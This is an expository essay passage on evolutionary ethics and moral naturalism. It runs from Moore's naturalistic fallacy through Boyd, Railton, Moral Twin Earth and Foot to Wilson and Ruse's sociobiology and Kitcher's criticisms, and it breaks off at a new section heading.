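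In *Naturalistic Ethics*, his second chapter, Moore considered health, which seems to suit a science of the good because doctors study it and everybody wants it. He thought its only scientific definition was the normal state of an organism. The genius of Socrates or Shakespeare was not normal, so if "healthy" means "normal", it is an open question whether health is good. If people use "healthy" partly to mean "good", then health is good by definition, but they are no longer using the word in the doctors' sense. Moore compared this with concluding that an animal and a joke must be the same thing because people call both a bull.

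### Moore on Spencer

Moore chose Spencer as his example of evolutionary ethics because Spencer was the best known, though he thought the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau committed the fallacy more clearly. Spencer had concluded that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. Moore replied that Spencer had shown only that such conduct was more evolved, not that it was better. He suspected that Spencer had left out this essential step because he took "better" to mean "more evolved".

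Moore knew that Spencer went on to argue from pleasure. But he objected that even if life is pleasant on the whole, more of it need not bring more pleasure, so Spencer could not consistently hold both that pleasure is the only good and that conduct producing more life is always better.

Moore also denied that evolution, in Spencer's sense of development from lower to higher, is a law of nature. He accepted natural selection as a law because it states what will happen under given conditions. But under other conditions, such as Huxley's ice age, the same law would lead from higher to lower, or to human extinction. Moore called the development of man a "temporary historical process" and thought people respected it mainly because they mistook it for a law of nature and assumed that such laws deserve respect.

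Moore's charge that Spencer committed the naturalistic fallacy is weaker. It rests on Spencer's loose phrases and his remark that virtue can be defined only in terms of happiness, and Moore admitted he could not be sure what Spencer meant. Spencer had argued openly that pleasure is what makes conduct good, and this can be a substantive claim even if "good" has no definition. Moore also accepted the second of Kitcher's four jobs for evolutionary theory, agreeing that it might show what people can achieve and how, though he thought few evolutionary moralists would be content with that.

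### A different mistake from Hume's

Later writers have used Moore's phrase "naturalistic fallacy" for several things. PhilPapers' *The naturalistic fallacy* separates the claim that moral concepts have non-moral definitions, the claim that moral properties are identical with natural ones, and the derivation of an "ought" from an "is". Moore did not clearly distinguish concepts from properties, and the third of these was Hume's subject.

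A person can make the mistake Moore identified without making the one Hume identified, and vice versa. Suppose a man says that "good" means "pleasant", observes that sugar is pleasant, and deduces that sugar is good. The deduction is valid given his definition, but Moore would reject the definition. Now suppose a woman observes that wolves live in packs and concludes, with no further premise, that people ought to live in groups. She has tried to derive an "ought" from an "is", as Hume warned against, but she has not defined anything. Moore's fallacy need not involve nature, since he accused philosophers who defined "good" by reference to a supernatural reality of the same error.

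### Frankena's objection

The American philosopher William Frankena replied to Moore in *The naturalistic fallacy* (1939). He pointed out that the supposed fallacy is the mistake of treating two properties as one, which has nothing special to do with nature or ethics, and he renamed it the "definist fallacy". But a philosopher who identifies goodness with pleasure makes this mistake only if goodness and pleasure are two properties, which is what the dispute is about. A critic must first show that the properties differ, and by then the accusation adds nothing. Frankena suggested that Moore's followers could at most say that their opponents suffered from a kind of moral blindness, and the opponents could reply that Moore's followers were imagining a property that did not exist.

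Frankena's objection does not refute the open question, which was meant to be independent evidence that there are two properties. But that evidence is fairly weak, because people can doubt a correct definition if it is complicated. A child who can recognise circles may wonder whether every circle is a set of points at the same distance from a centre. Perhaps "good" also has a definition, which people can doubt because they have not thought it through.

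### Water and H₂O

Many naturalists do not need a definition of "good", because they think goodness could be a natural property in the way that water is H₂O. "This is water, but is it H₂O?" was once an open question too. In the 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained how the answer to such a question can be yes. People use "water" for whatever stuff is in the rivers and rain around them, and chemists find out what that stuff is. Moore's own comparison with yellow raises the same difficulty for him, since someone may agree that "yellow" does not *mean* anything about light waves and still think physicists found out what yellow is.

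This defeats Moore's argument as a proof. To establish that goodness is a natural property, a naturalist needs to name a candidate property, show how people could have been talking about it all along, and give some reason to think that it explains something.

### Boyd's cluster of goods

The American philosopher Richard Boyd offered all three. *How to Be a Moral Realist* (Boyd 1988) begins with properties such as health. Sound sleep, a good appetite, strength and resistance to infection tend to occur together, partly because they support one another and partly because the same bodily processes sustain them all. Boyd calls such a group a "homeostatic property cluster". Doctors have to discover which properties belong to it, since nobody can list them just by thinking about the word "healthy". The cluster also has vague edges. A person may have some of the properties and lack others, and there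 may be no fact about which of two patients is healthier. Biological species have vague edges too, because evolution produces populations halfway between an old species and a new one.

Boyd thinks that moral goodness has the same structure:

- People have various needs, and the things that satisfy them are human goods. They probably include health, love and friendship, cooperative work, control over one's own life, art and recreation.
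- In moderation, these goods support one another. Friends help each other through illness, for example, and healthy people find it easier to work together.
- Social arrangements also hold the goods together. Boyd suggests mutual respect, democracy, social equality, courtesy and access to education.
- Actions, policies and character traits are good to the extent that they promote these goods or strengthen whatever holds them together.

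Boyd compares a good person to a good car designer, who has to balance economy, speed, comfort and durability and looks for improvements that allow more of each at once.

Boyd thinks that observation plays the same part in ethics as it does in science. He includes observing oneself and understanding others by sympathy, as psychologists and historians do. He counts moral intuitions as trained judgments, like a physicist's hunch about which hypothesis will work. Trained judgment is reliable only if it developed from beliefs that were roughly right about something. Seventeenth-century chemists were wrong about almost everything, but they were right that the behaviour of substances depends on tiny stable particles, and their successors could build on that. Boyd thinks that moral inquiry had a better start, because natural selection and ordinary psychology explain why people can recognise many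 of their own needs. If he is right, testing principles against moral experience, as Held suggests, is more than comparing one opinion with another, because people learn from experience what they need.

He treats history as a series of experiments. He thinks people could learn how much they need art only once some of them had the leisure to make it, and could see how deeply wrong slavery was only after the first limited democracies. In 1988, a year before the communist governments of eastern Europe began to collapse, he added that data on equality were only beginning to arrive from the first socialist societies. People have drawn very different lessons from those societies. Such disagreement is to be expected if goodness is an empirical matter, although historical data are much harder to interpret than a chemist's.

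The list of goods is the weak point, because wealth, weapons and deference also support one another. A warlord's wealth buys weapons, weapons protect the wealth, and both make people deferential. If mutual support were enough, this cluster would be a kind of goodness. Boyd excludes it because he starts from human needs, but a critic can ask why goodness consists in meeting everyone's needs. Boyd answers that concern for human well-being has always helped to control how people use the word "good", much as water has controlled the use of "water". He argues that even the doctrine of the divine right of kings was useful to kings only because talk of rights had some connection with everyone else's needs.

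### Railton's better-informed self

The American philosopher Peter Railton started from what people want. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. To find out what is good for him, Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and no faults of reasoning. What is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want if he were about to take Lonnie's place. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

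The test is what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie, not for himself, because Lonnie-Plus isn't ill. Facts about Lonnie's body and situation make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus's opinion only helps us find out which facts matter. Because those facts hold whether or not Lonnie knows them, they can explain what happens. If he drinks the milk he will feel worse, and a fellow sufferer who happens to want water will recover. Lonnie may even learn by accident. In Railton's story he buys a familiar fizzy drink, feels better, buys more, and on later journeys comes to want clear drinks whenever he feels this way.

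Railton then extends the account from what is good for one person to what is morally right. An act or practice is right if people would rationally approve of it when fully informed and counting the interests of everyone affected equally. In the village example, suppose 40 families want to clear the forest and 60 families live downstream. The invented figures represent how much clearing the forest matters to each family.

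| | Each village family | Each downstream family | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they want now | +5 | 0 | (40 × 5) + (60 × 0) = +200 |
| What they would want if fully informed | +2 | −2 | (40 × 2) − (60 × 2) = −40 |

The villagers overrate the new fields because they do not know how much their children's diet depends on the forest. The downstream families are indifferent because they do not know that their stream will dry up in summer. The villagers should clear the forest if we go by present wants, but not if we go by Railton's standard. Adding up the families' interests requires a way to compare them, a problem Bentham also faced. Railton proposes to ask whether satisfying the first family's interest would matter more to me, if I were in its place, than satisfying the second family's would if I were in that family's place. He assumes that well-informed people would mostly agree on the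 answer.

Railton argues that facts about what is right can explain events. He begins with a roof that collapsed under snow because its rafters ought to have been thicker. A builder could restate this "ought" as a fact about what a roof needs to bear such a load. Similarly, he says, a society that ignores one group's interests builds up a potential for unrest, even if everybody in it believes that it is just. When circumstances allow, the group presses for better treatment, and the society's rules may move closer to what is right. He cites revolts against feudalism and campaigns for the vote. He doesn't claim that this always happens, and he points out that plantation slavery appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

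A rival theory, that societies respond to groups in proportion to the trouble they can cause, fits this evidence about as well. Railton himself expects the trend to favour groups that can mobilise, and he recognises that children and future generations, who cannot, depend on others to take up their interests. So unrest is evidence that people's interests affect what happens, but much weaker evidence for the equal weighting of interests that makes Railton's standard a moral one.

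Railton also concedes that morality does not give every rational person a reason to obey it. A knave may agree that an act is unjust and ask, "But what is that to me?" Railton compares this to logic, where contradictory beliefs are faulty even if the believer has no good reason to spend years hunting for them. He also admits that a critic can always ask whether something that meets his standards is really good or right. He offers his definitions as reforms of ordinary usage, which people can judge by how well they preserve the point of moral words and how much they help to explain. This is a sensible reply to Moore, but it means that a person who prefers a different reform has not overlooked a fact.

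### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, two American philosophers, attacked the comparison with water. They adapted Putnam's story about Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ instead of H₂O. The inhabitants speak a language much like English and call this liquid "water". If one of them says "Water is not H₂O", he is not contradicting our chemists, because his word refers to XYZ.

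In the Moral Twin Earth thought experiment, the property that controls how people on Earth use "right" is producing the best results for everyone. On Moral Twin Earth, it is conformity to strict duties, because people there feel guilt a little more readily and sympathy a little less. An Earthling says it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it is not. If moral words worked like "water", both would be making true claims about different properties, and they would not be contradicting each other. But almost everyone who hears the story thinks they disagree.

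Horgan and Timmons infer that moral words do not work like "water". In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step* (1996), they direct the argument at Boyd, Railton and the American philosopher David Brink. The easy step is to adopt the theory of meaning that was supposed to rescue realism. The argument revives Moore's open question at the level of communities. Even when we know which natural property controls our use of "right", we can ask whether acts with that property are right, and the Twin Earthling seems to be asking that question.

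Some naturalists accept the unwelcome conclusion that the two speakers do not contradict each other, whatever we may feel. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) examines this strategy at length. The conclusion is easier to believe once we see that people can be in conflict without contradicting each other. If two people share a car, and one wants to drive to the sea but the other to the mountains, they disagree about what to do, though neither has said anything false. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling standing beside the same innocent person are in a similar position. The Danish philosopher Jørn Sønderholm argued that our intuitions about the story are unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended them in a reply, *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*.

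Other naturalists reject the causal theory of reference. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* notes that the objection is to the use of causal theories of reference for moral words, so a naturalist with a different theory may avoid it. In *Good on Twin Earth* (1997), Geoffrey Sayre-McCord defended, without offering definitions of moral words, the view that moral claims are true or false. Besides causal control, Boyd requires that what people say about the good tend to become truer of the property in question as they learn more. He also thinks that translators recognise a foreign word as moral by its link with human goods and harms. On this view, if the people of Moral Twin Earth are using a moral word, it refers to the same thing as ours, and one of the two communities has a mistaken theory of it.

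This last reply seems the best, but it makes a connection with human well-being part of what counts as moral talk. Someone who thinks strict duties hold regardless of their effect on human well-being will say that Boyd has assumed his conclusion in setting up the test.

*Good as Usual* (2025), by the British philosopher Timothy Williamson, is the most prominent recent contribution. Williamson thinks that moral words and moral knowledge are much less exceptional than philosophers have supposed. He considers Sharon Street's claim that, if another community's word "good" picked out a different property, no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would show whose use was better. He asks why this should prevent both communities from stating truths that do not depend on anybody's mind. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) agrees and notes that Boyd made much the same point in 1988.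 Only the choice of which property a word names depends on us, as it does for every word.

This is a good defence of the claim that there are moral facts, but it gives little help to anyone who has to act. If the Twin Earthlings' property is called "twin-right", a doctor might know that it is right to sacrifice one patient and twin-right not to, and still have to decide what to do. The American philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane argued in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020) that an open question of this kind remains even if all the moral facts are known. The problem is not specific to naturalism, because non-natural facts of Moore's kind would leave the same question open.

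### Foot and the goodness of living things

Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* discusses an Aristotelian reply that goes back to the British philosopher Peter Geach. In 1956 Geach argued that "good" works like "big". A big flea is not a big animal, and we can't tell how large something must be to count as big until we know what kind of thing it is. "Good" likewise depends on the noun that follows it, as in MacIntyre's examples of the watch and the farmer. If so, Earthlings and Twin Earthlings who argue about what makes a good human being are talking about the same thing, provided they are the same kind of creature.

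In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the British philosopher Philippa Foot drew standards for living things from statements about how a species lives, such as "Wolves hunt in packs", and from the part the behaviour plays in the animals' lives. *Four Faces of Moral Realism* (Finlay 2007) places her among the naturalists who, unlike Railton, do not base goodness on what people want. Her statements about species are not averages, since most members of a species may die too young to complete its characteristic way of life. By her standards, a wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt is defective, and so is a bee that finds nectar but does not tell the others by dancing.

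Foot thought that judgments about human character have the same form. Human beings cannot get what they need without cooperating, and they cannot cooperate well unless they can rely on one another's word. A person who breaks promises whenever it is to their advantage is therefore defective as a human being, much as the idle wolf is defective as a wolf. People also choose how to live, so Foot did not measure a human life by survival and reproduction alone. She thought that being unable to have children is a defect, but that choosing not to have them need not be.

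Biologists may object that this misdescribes living things. Natural selection favours traits that help an animal leave more descendants, whether or not the animal itself does well. Male redback spiders often somersault onto the female's fangs during mating, and males that she eats tend to fertilise more of her eggs. William FitzPatrick argued in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) that the functions biologists find in organisms serve gene replication and often conflict with the organism's welfare. If the species sets the standard, a male lion that spares another male's cubs is defective, and there may be human equivalents.

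Foot had replied that she did not mean "function" in this sense. To call a trait an adaptation is to make a claim about the history of a species, whereas she was talking about the part a trait plays in the life of the species now. This avoids the confusion, but it means that evolutionary theory can't help her decide which traits belong to the human way of life. Suspicion of strangers is as widespread as keeping promises, and it too has helped groups survive. To count honesty as part of human flourishing and hostility as a defect, she needs a view of what a good human life is like. Moore's question about health therefore applies again, though Foot could fairly say that she had never equated the healthy with the normal.

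### How philosophers divide

The most recent large survey of professional philosophers dates from 2020. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62 percent of the 1,719 who answered accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 percent towards anti-realism. Another question, whose wording appears in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, offered five positions:

| Position | What it holds | Share, roughly |
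|---|---|---|
| Naturalist realism | There are moral facts, and they are natural facts | 32% |
| Non-naturalism | There are moral facts, but they are not natural facts (Moore's view) | 27% |
| Constructivism | Moral truths depend on what people would accept or are committed to | 21% |
| Expressivism | Moral judgments mainly express attitudes | 11% |
| Error theory | Moral judgments claim to state facts, but there are none | 5% |

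Naturalist realism is therefore the most popular single view, though about two in three philosophers prefer another. About half of those surveyed called themselves naturalists about philosophy in general, so some who think philosophy should stay close to science evidently do not expect science to find moral facts.

### What science would do if the naturalists were right

On Boyd's or Railton's theory, scientists would do more than supply facts for people to combine with principles they already hold. If explanations that mention goodness or rightness worked better than those that don't, scientists could do Kitcher's third job by providing evidence that ethics is objective. They could even do the fourth. Suppose psychologists discovered an unnoticed human need and showed that meeting it supports all the others. On Boyd's theory they would have discovered something good, and the claim that it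 is good would not rest on an earlier moral principle about that need.

They could do this only after somebody had established that goodness *is* the meeting of human needs, and the evidence for that is partly philosophical, including theories of how words refer to things and judgments about whether imaginary people on another planet would be disagreeing with us. Railton's equal weighting of interests also rests partly on philosophical evidence. Science has a smaller role in Foot's account, since a naturalist's description of human life would not show which parts of it are worth having.

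Boyd and Railton also expected most of the evidence to come from history, psychology, medicine and the social sciences. Evolutionary biology played a small role in both theories, mainly to explain why people are fairly good at recognising what they need. Edward O. Wilson had already claimed a much larger role for it in 1975.

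## Sociobiology's claim on ethics, 1975 to 1993

Wilson, a Harvard zoologist and an authority on ants, defined sociobiology in *Sociobiology: The New Synthesis* as the systematic study of the biological basis of social behaviour in all animals, including humans. In the last chapter he proposed that biologists take over ethics from philosophers for a time so that it could be "biologicized".

On the first page of *Sociobiology*, quoted in FlexPub's *Human Sociobiology*, Wilson argued that philosophers who try to intuit the standards of good and evil are consulting their emotions, which come from the hypothalamus and limbic system, parts of the brain that natural selection produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that moral philosophers mainly want to know what justifies moral principles, not what causes moral behaviour. But philosophers do rely on intuitions, so learning where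 these come from might still give them a reason to trust some less than others.

Wilson's critics feared a revival of social Darwinism. Kaufman (2013) describes a scientific meeting in February 1978 where protesters rushed the stage, chanted that Wilson was a racist, and threw a cup of water at him before he gave his talk.

### Why animals help each other

Sociobiologists could explain self-sacrifice better than Darwin, who had appealed to competition between tribes. In 1964 the British biologist William Hamilton showed that helping can spread without such competition if it benefits the helpers' relatives. Biologists call this kin selection.

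Suppose a gene makes an animal give up *c* offspring of its own so that a relative can have *b* more. A parent passes any one gene to about half its offspring, so the helper loses *c*/2 copies of the gene. Let *r* be the relatedness of the two animals, the probability that the relative carries the same gene because both inherited it from a recent common ancestor. This is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. The relative's extra offspring then carry *r* × *b*/2 copies on average. The gene gains more copies than it loses if

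*r* × *b* > *c*.

This is Hamilton's rule. Male wild turkeys sometimes court females in pairs, although only the dominant male mates. The American biologist Alan Krakauer reported in 2005 that the average relatedness of such partners was 0.42, and that a dominant male with a partner fathered 6.1 more offspring than a male courting alone. The subordinate male gives up roughly the 0.9 offspring that a lone male fathered on average. Since 0.42 × 6.1 is about 2.6, which is more than 0.9, the subordinate's genes do better if he helps. If the partners were cousins, the benefit would be 0.125 × 6.1, or about 0.8, and he would do better to court alone.

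Help between unrelated animals needs another explanation, and in 1971 the American biologist Robert Trivers proposed reciprocal altruism. He imagined a drowning man who has a one in two chance of dying if nobody jumps in. If someone does, the chance that both drown is one in twenty, and otherwise both survive. A rescuer who never needs help gains nothing from taking that risk. But if the rescuer is later drowning and the other man jumps in, each has exchanged a one in two chance of dying for two risks of one in twenty, or about one in ten altogether.

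A man who accepts rescue but never rescues others does better than one who returns the favour, so reciprocal altruism will not last unless people can recognise cheats and refuse to help them. Trivers suggested that gratitude, guilt, sympathy and anger at cheats evolved to manage these exchanges of help. If he was right, natural selection had produced several of the feelings that Hutcheson and Hume thought morality depended on.

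### From genes to moral codes

Wilson joined forces with Michael Ruse, a philosopher of biology at the University of Guelph in Canada. Ruse and Wilson (1986), in *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, gave the fullest statement of their case. They held that two beliefs were wrong: that moral truths exist outside the human body, and that there is an absolute barrier between "is" and "ought". They thought that moral codes arise in four stages:

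1. Over tens of thousands of years of intensely social life, mutation and selection produced groups of genes that favour cooperation.
2. These genes give rise to epigenetic rules, inherited biases in mental development that make some choices or beliefs easier to acquire than others.
3. Under the influence of these rules, people come to feel that certain actions are right and others wrong, and choose accordingly from the options their culture offers.
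4. Societies narrow these choices and harden them into codes by making agreements and declaring some rules sacred.

Ruse and Wilson compared the last stage to the growth of common law, in which people learn by experience which rules they can live with. They denied that genes dictate any single behaviour. In their view, the mind learns some things quickly and others hardly at all, and is neither a blank slate nor a machine with fixed outputs.

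This does not yet explain why people feel *obliged* to help. Ruse (1987) argues in *Darwinism and Determinism* that humans evolved this feeling because the alternatives work badly for an animal like us. Ants cooperate blindly, which often fails when circumstances change. A queen has enough offspring to lose a few hundred, but a human mother has too few to lose one or two. Humans who calculated their genetic interest before every act would have been too slow. A feeling that one ought to help is quick and usually good enough.

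Ruse and Wilson added that the feeling works only because it seems to be more than a feeling. People cooperate better, they argued, if they are "deceived by their genes" into believing in an objective morality that binds everyone. In their view, this does not make people secretly selfish. A woman who pulls a stranger's child out of a river acts because she thinks it right, although she has this motive because it helped her ancestors leave descendants.

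Ruse and Wilson gave no evidence that belief in objective morality improves cooperation. It may well do so, but people also follow rules they know to be conventions, such as driving on the left, and get angry at those who break them, though following traffic rules requires little sacrifice. Testing the claim would require comparing people who believe morality is objective with otherwise similar people who do not.

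### Colours

Much of their evidence for epigenetic rules came from research on colour. People see a steady change when light brightens steadily, but when its wavelength changes steadily across the spectrum, they see four broad bands (blue, green, yellow and red) with narrow ambiguous zones between them. The cells of the eye and visual pathways partly explain why.

In 1969 the American scholars Brent Berlin and Paul Kay asked native speakers of twenty languages, among them Arabic, Thai and Tzeltal, to place their colour words on a colour chart. Ruse and Wilson report that the words fell into four clusters that matched the bands, with very few in the zones between. Most of the speakers lived around San Francisco and knew English, which may have influenced their answers. But a later survey, which questioned speakers of 110 unwritten languages in their own communities, also found that colour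 words cluster.

The American psychologist Eleanor Rosch then tested whether some colour words are easier to learn, working with the Dani of New Guinea, who had very few colour words. One group of volunteers learned invented words for colours in the middle of the four bands, and another learned similar words for colours away from the middle. The first group learned about twice as fast, and volunteers who could choose between the two sets more often chose the one for the middle colours. About thirty years later, Debi Roberson and her colleagues ran similar tests with the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea and found little sign of such an advantage. The evidence for a general tendency in colour naming is fairly good, but the learning experiment is less secure than it looked in 1986.

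Ruse and Wilson acknowledged that such examples are of little immediate concern to moral philosophers. They were trying to show that inherited biases exist and can influence a culture, and they added other cases. People easily come to fear snakes, spiders and heights, for instance, but rarely have phobias of guns or electric sockets, which now kill far more people in many countries. None of these biases involves a judgment of right and wrong.

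### Children reared together

Ruse and Wilson's one moral example was incest between brothers and sisters. Children of such unions more often inherit two copies of the same defective gene, and more of them die or are disabled. Most people through history did not know this, yet nearly all avoided sex with their siblings. Their explanation, which goes back to the Finnish sociologist Edvard Westermarck in 1891, is that children who live closely together before about age six rarely desire each other sexually as adults. Brothers and sisters usually live together, so selection could favour this tendency even among people who did not know its benefits.

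To test the explanation, researchers need unrelated children who grew up like siblings. Israeli kibbutzim had such children because they used to raise them apart from their parents, in small groups of boys and girls of the same age. The sociologist Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people who had grown up on kibbutzim. Only 14 were between members of the same group, and none of those couples had been together throughout their first six years.

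These figures mean little without an estimate of how many such marriages to expect. If each person had five members of the opposite sex in their group and chose at random from 500 possible partners, 1 percent of marriages, about 28, would be within the group. The true figure might be lower, because men often marry women a few years younger. In 2009 Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai published interviews with 60 people who had grown up in this system. Most described either attraction to some of their peers or indifference, and hardly any described aversion. But Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel reported in 2012 that the longer people had lived with their kibbutz peers, the stronger their aversion to the idea of sex with them.

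Evidence from Taiwan is better, because people there did marry those they grew up with. In a "minor marriage", a family adopted a baby girl, raised her with their son, and had the two marry when they were old enough. The American anthropologist Arthur Wolf compared these with ordinary arranged marriages, in which the couple met as adults. His fullest study, published in 1995, covered more than 14,000 women. If the girl had joined the household before she was about thirty months old, the marriage was roughly three times as likely to end in divorce and produced nearly 40 percent fewer children. About a third of these wives reportedly committed adultery, compared with a tenth of the others.

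Marriages with girls who had been adopted later did much better, and this age effect is the strongest reason to believe that early closeness itself reduces desire. Wives in minor marriages may also have been unhappy for other reasons, since these marriages were cheap and had low status, and some families treated adopted girls badly. But those reasons do not explain the age effect.

Ruse and Wilson's argument also depended on the claim that cultures reinforce the inhibition with formal taboos, and the same evidence makes this doubtful. The kibbutzim had no rule against marriage between peers, and Taiwanese families insisted on it. If the inhibition existed in these places, it did not produce a moral code against such marriages. The Scottish anthropologist James Frazer had already asked Westermarck in 1910 why any society would forbid what nobody wants to do. The English philosopher Bernard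 Williams later pointed out that the inhibition concerns people who were reared together, whereas the taboo concerns relatives.

Some later evidence connects closeness in childhood with moral opinion. In 2003 Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides asked students to rank a list of offences by how wrong they were. Students who had lived longer with a sibling of the opposite sex tended to rank incest between other siblings as worse. So early experience may affect how strongly people condemn incest, but it does not explain why they have the taboo.

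The rest of morality had much less support. Ruse and Wilson said that scientists had least studied the traits people most admire, such as altruism. They suggested that the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice as fairness looks like a product of reciprocal altruism. Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their place in society, and Ruse argued that natural selection has in effect made this choice for us. But reciprocal altruism favours helping those who can help in return, whereas someone who did not know whether they would be severely disabled would also want help for those who cannot.

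Sober, an American philosopher of biology, thinks no single argument shows that sociobiology must fail or must succeed, so one has to examine each of its explanations. By that standard, Ruse and Wilson had a good explanation of one sexual inhibition and a promising idea about cooperation.

### A species with other morals

Ruse and Wilson nevertheless concluded that there can be "no genuinely objective external ethical premises". Wilson had already used a fantasy about intelligent termites, in his 1979 lecture *Comparative Social Theory*, to suggest that human morality occupies only a tiny part of the range of possible moralities. In the 1986 article, he and Ruse imagined an alien species whose members regard cannibalism, incest, parricide and eating each other's faeces as highly moral. Many animals do some of these things to survive. If humans had descended from such animals, they would presumably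 feel just as certain that these practices were right.

Darwin had imagined people reared like hive-bees, but he did not conclude that there are no moral truths. Ruse and Wilson's argument runs as follows:

1. A species' ethical premises come from its epigenetic rules.
2. Its epigenetic rules come from its particular evolutionary history.
3. So intelligent species with different histories would probably have different ethical premises.
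4. So no moral principles exist outside the nature of particular species.

The last step does not follow. Species with different histories might also have different beliefs about astronomy, and some of those beliefs would be wrong. Epoché Magazine's *Can Evolution Debunk Our Moral Beliefs* traces the mistake to two uses of "ethical laws". Ruse and Wilson say ethical laws can change through genetic evolution and therefore cannot be eternal truths, but evolution changes what a species *believes* the laws to be. Belief in slavery depended on social conditions, but that is no reason to think there was no fact about whether slavery was wrong.

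Ruse and Wilson could have drawn the weaker conclusion that we have no reason to expect our moral beliefs to be correct. The American philosopher Robert Nozick had suggested that evolution might have led people to moral truths, much as it enabled them to notice physical dangers. Ruse and Wilson asked why anyone should think that the present state of human evolution matches such truths. If such truths exist, they wrote, "perhaps cannibalism is obligatory". This argument for the weaker conclusion is much better, and Sharon Street and Richard Joyce later developed versions of it in detail.

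Ruse and Wilson also argued that objective morality is redundant, because people would go on believing in right and wrong even if there were no moral facts. Whether that is true depends on what a moral fact is. Their explanation of moral belief does not seem to need Hutcheson's God or Moore's non-natural goodness. But Boyd thinks that goodness consists largely in meeting human needs, and Ruse and Wilson explain the spread of moral feelings by the fact that people who cooperated met their needs better. On Boyd's theory, then, their explanation depends on moral facts.

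Ruse and Wilson denied that their view lets each person choose a morality. They held that the epigenetic rules are relative to the species, not the individual, and that cultures tend to converge because people's rules are so similar. They did allow for some variation between populations, as with drinking. Most Chinese and Japanese people convert alcohol quickly into acetaldehyde, which causes flushing and nausea, and break this down slowly. Most Europeans process both slowly and can drink more, which may partly explain why drinking customs differ between the two groups. Ruse and Wilson expected genes to account for only a minute part of cultural diversity. But if two human populations did differ in their inherited moral biases, the theory would give no way to decide between them, just as it gives none between humans and termites. Ruse wrote in *Evolutionary Theory and Christian Ethics* that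 Darwinism does point to "an essential relativism about morality".

### A code for the distant future

Ruse and Wilson denied that ethics is objective, but they expected science to improve it. They granted that "is" and "ought" differ in meaning, and that explaining a feeling does not automatically recommend it. But they thought people could make sounder and more lasting agreements if they knew which feelings are deeply ingrained and which no longer serve any purpose.

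In their most interesting example, a generation that cuts down its forests may thrive while the next ten starve. Evolution prepared people mainly for immediate moral problems, such as saving a child or fighting an enemy. Ruse and Wilson hoped that research would show how our short-term moral insights fail our long-term needs, and how to correct them. Such research would certainly be useful. But if moral feelings evolved for short-term problems, they are not our reason to care about the tenth generation, and Ruse and Wilson do not give one. They assume, as most people would, that the starvation of distant descendants matters, which is itself a moral principle.

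Two years later, Antony Duff, a philosopher at the University of Stirling, published a discussion of their article under the same title with a question mark added, *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science?* (Duff 1988).

### Kitcher's reply

Kitcher criticised the science of human sociobiology in *Vaulting Ambition* (1985). "Four Ways of 'Biologicizing' Ethics" (1993) distinguishes four roles biology could play in ethics, and attacks Wilson's attempts to show that ethics is not objective and to find new fundamental moral principles.

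Kitcher compares ethics with mathematics and physics on the question of objectivity. People can count and judge distances because of their evolved brains, and natural selection probably favoured those who did these things well. Nobody concludes from this that arithmetic is a matter of feeling. So evidence that a capacity evolved is not enough to show that its judgments have no objective truth.

A defender of Ruse and Wilson can reply that arithmetic is different, because the truth of the sums helps to explain why counting was useful. If two lions go into a cave and one comes out, a man who thinks the cave is empty is likely to die because one lion is still there. It is harder to see how the truth of a moral belief, apart from the belief's effect on cooperation, could have helped anyone survive. This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, which now depends on whether moral truth helps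 to explain why moral beliefs were useful, rather than on the mere fact that they evolved. In 1987 Ruse had instead denied that numbers exist in a realm of their own and said that people think mathematically because it proved adaptive. If so, ethics is no worse off than arithmetic, which few people would call an illusion.

Kitcher also criticized a principle from Wilson's *On Human Nature* (1978). Wilson knew that innate desires conflict, so people must decide which to encourage. He suggested that a new ethics should begin with "the cardinal value of the survival of human genes" in a common pool. He reasoned that a child receives half its genes from each parent, so a descendant ten generations later carries on average only (1/2)^10, or about a thousandth, of any one ancestor's genes. Each person is a brief combination of genes that come from the common pool and soon return to it.

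The fact that a person's genes will soon be scattered is a good reason for them not to take much pride in their lineage, but it does not show that people ought to preserve the gene pool. Someone who learns this might equally conclude that genes do not matter and that the welfare of living people does. Wilson needed the premise that the survival of human genes is good, which does not follow from the facts about inheritance.

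Kitcher argues that the principle is also false. Suppose that after some catastrophe the human gene pool will survive only if a man and a woman have children together, and the woman refuses. He may have been cruel to her, or she may foresee miserable lives for the children. If people ought to do whatever the survival of the gene pool requires, the man ought to force her, and perhaps to kill anyone who defends her. Few people who think about this case will accept the principle.

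Wilson might have answered that the survival of the gene pool was only one of his values. He also listed genetic diversity and universal human rights. He thought people would accept such rights because they are mammals, and mammals pursue their own interests and resist exploitation. A right not to be raped would forbid what the survival of the gene pool requires. But Wilson would then have to say which value takes priority, and he could not work that out from facts about heredity or mammals.

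Kitcher also accuses Wilson of wavering. When Wilson attacks philosophers and theologians, he treats moral judgments as expressions of feelings that arise in the limbic system, but he also promises a wiser and more enduring code in the future. If ethics is only feeling, the new code will express different feelings from the old one, but it is not clear what would make it better. Wilson could say that it would better satisfy what people want after reflection, which is close to Railton's theory. But then some moral claims are true, and he should not have said that ethics is merely emotion. Endurance is not enough to make a code better either, since the caste system lasted for many centuries.

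### Ruse gives up justification

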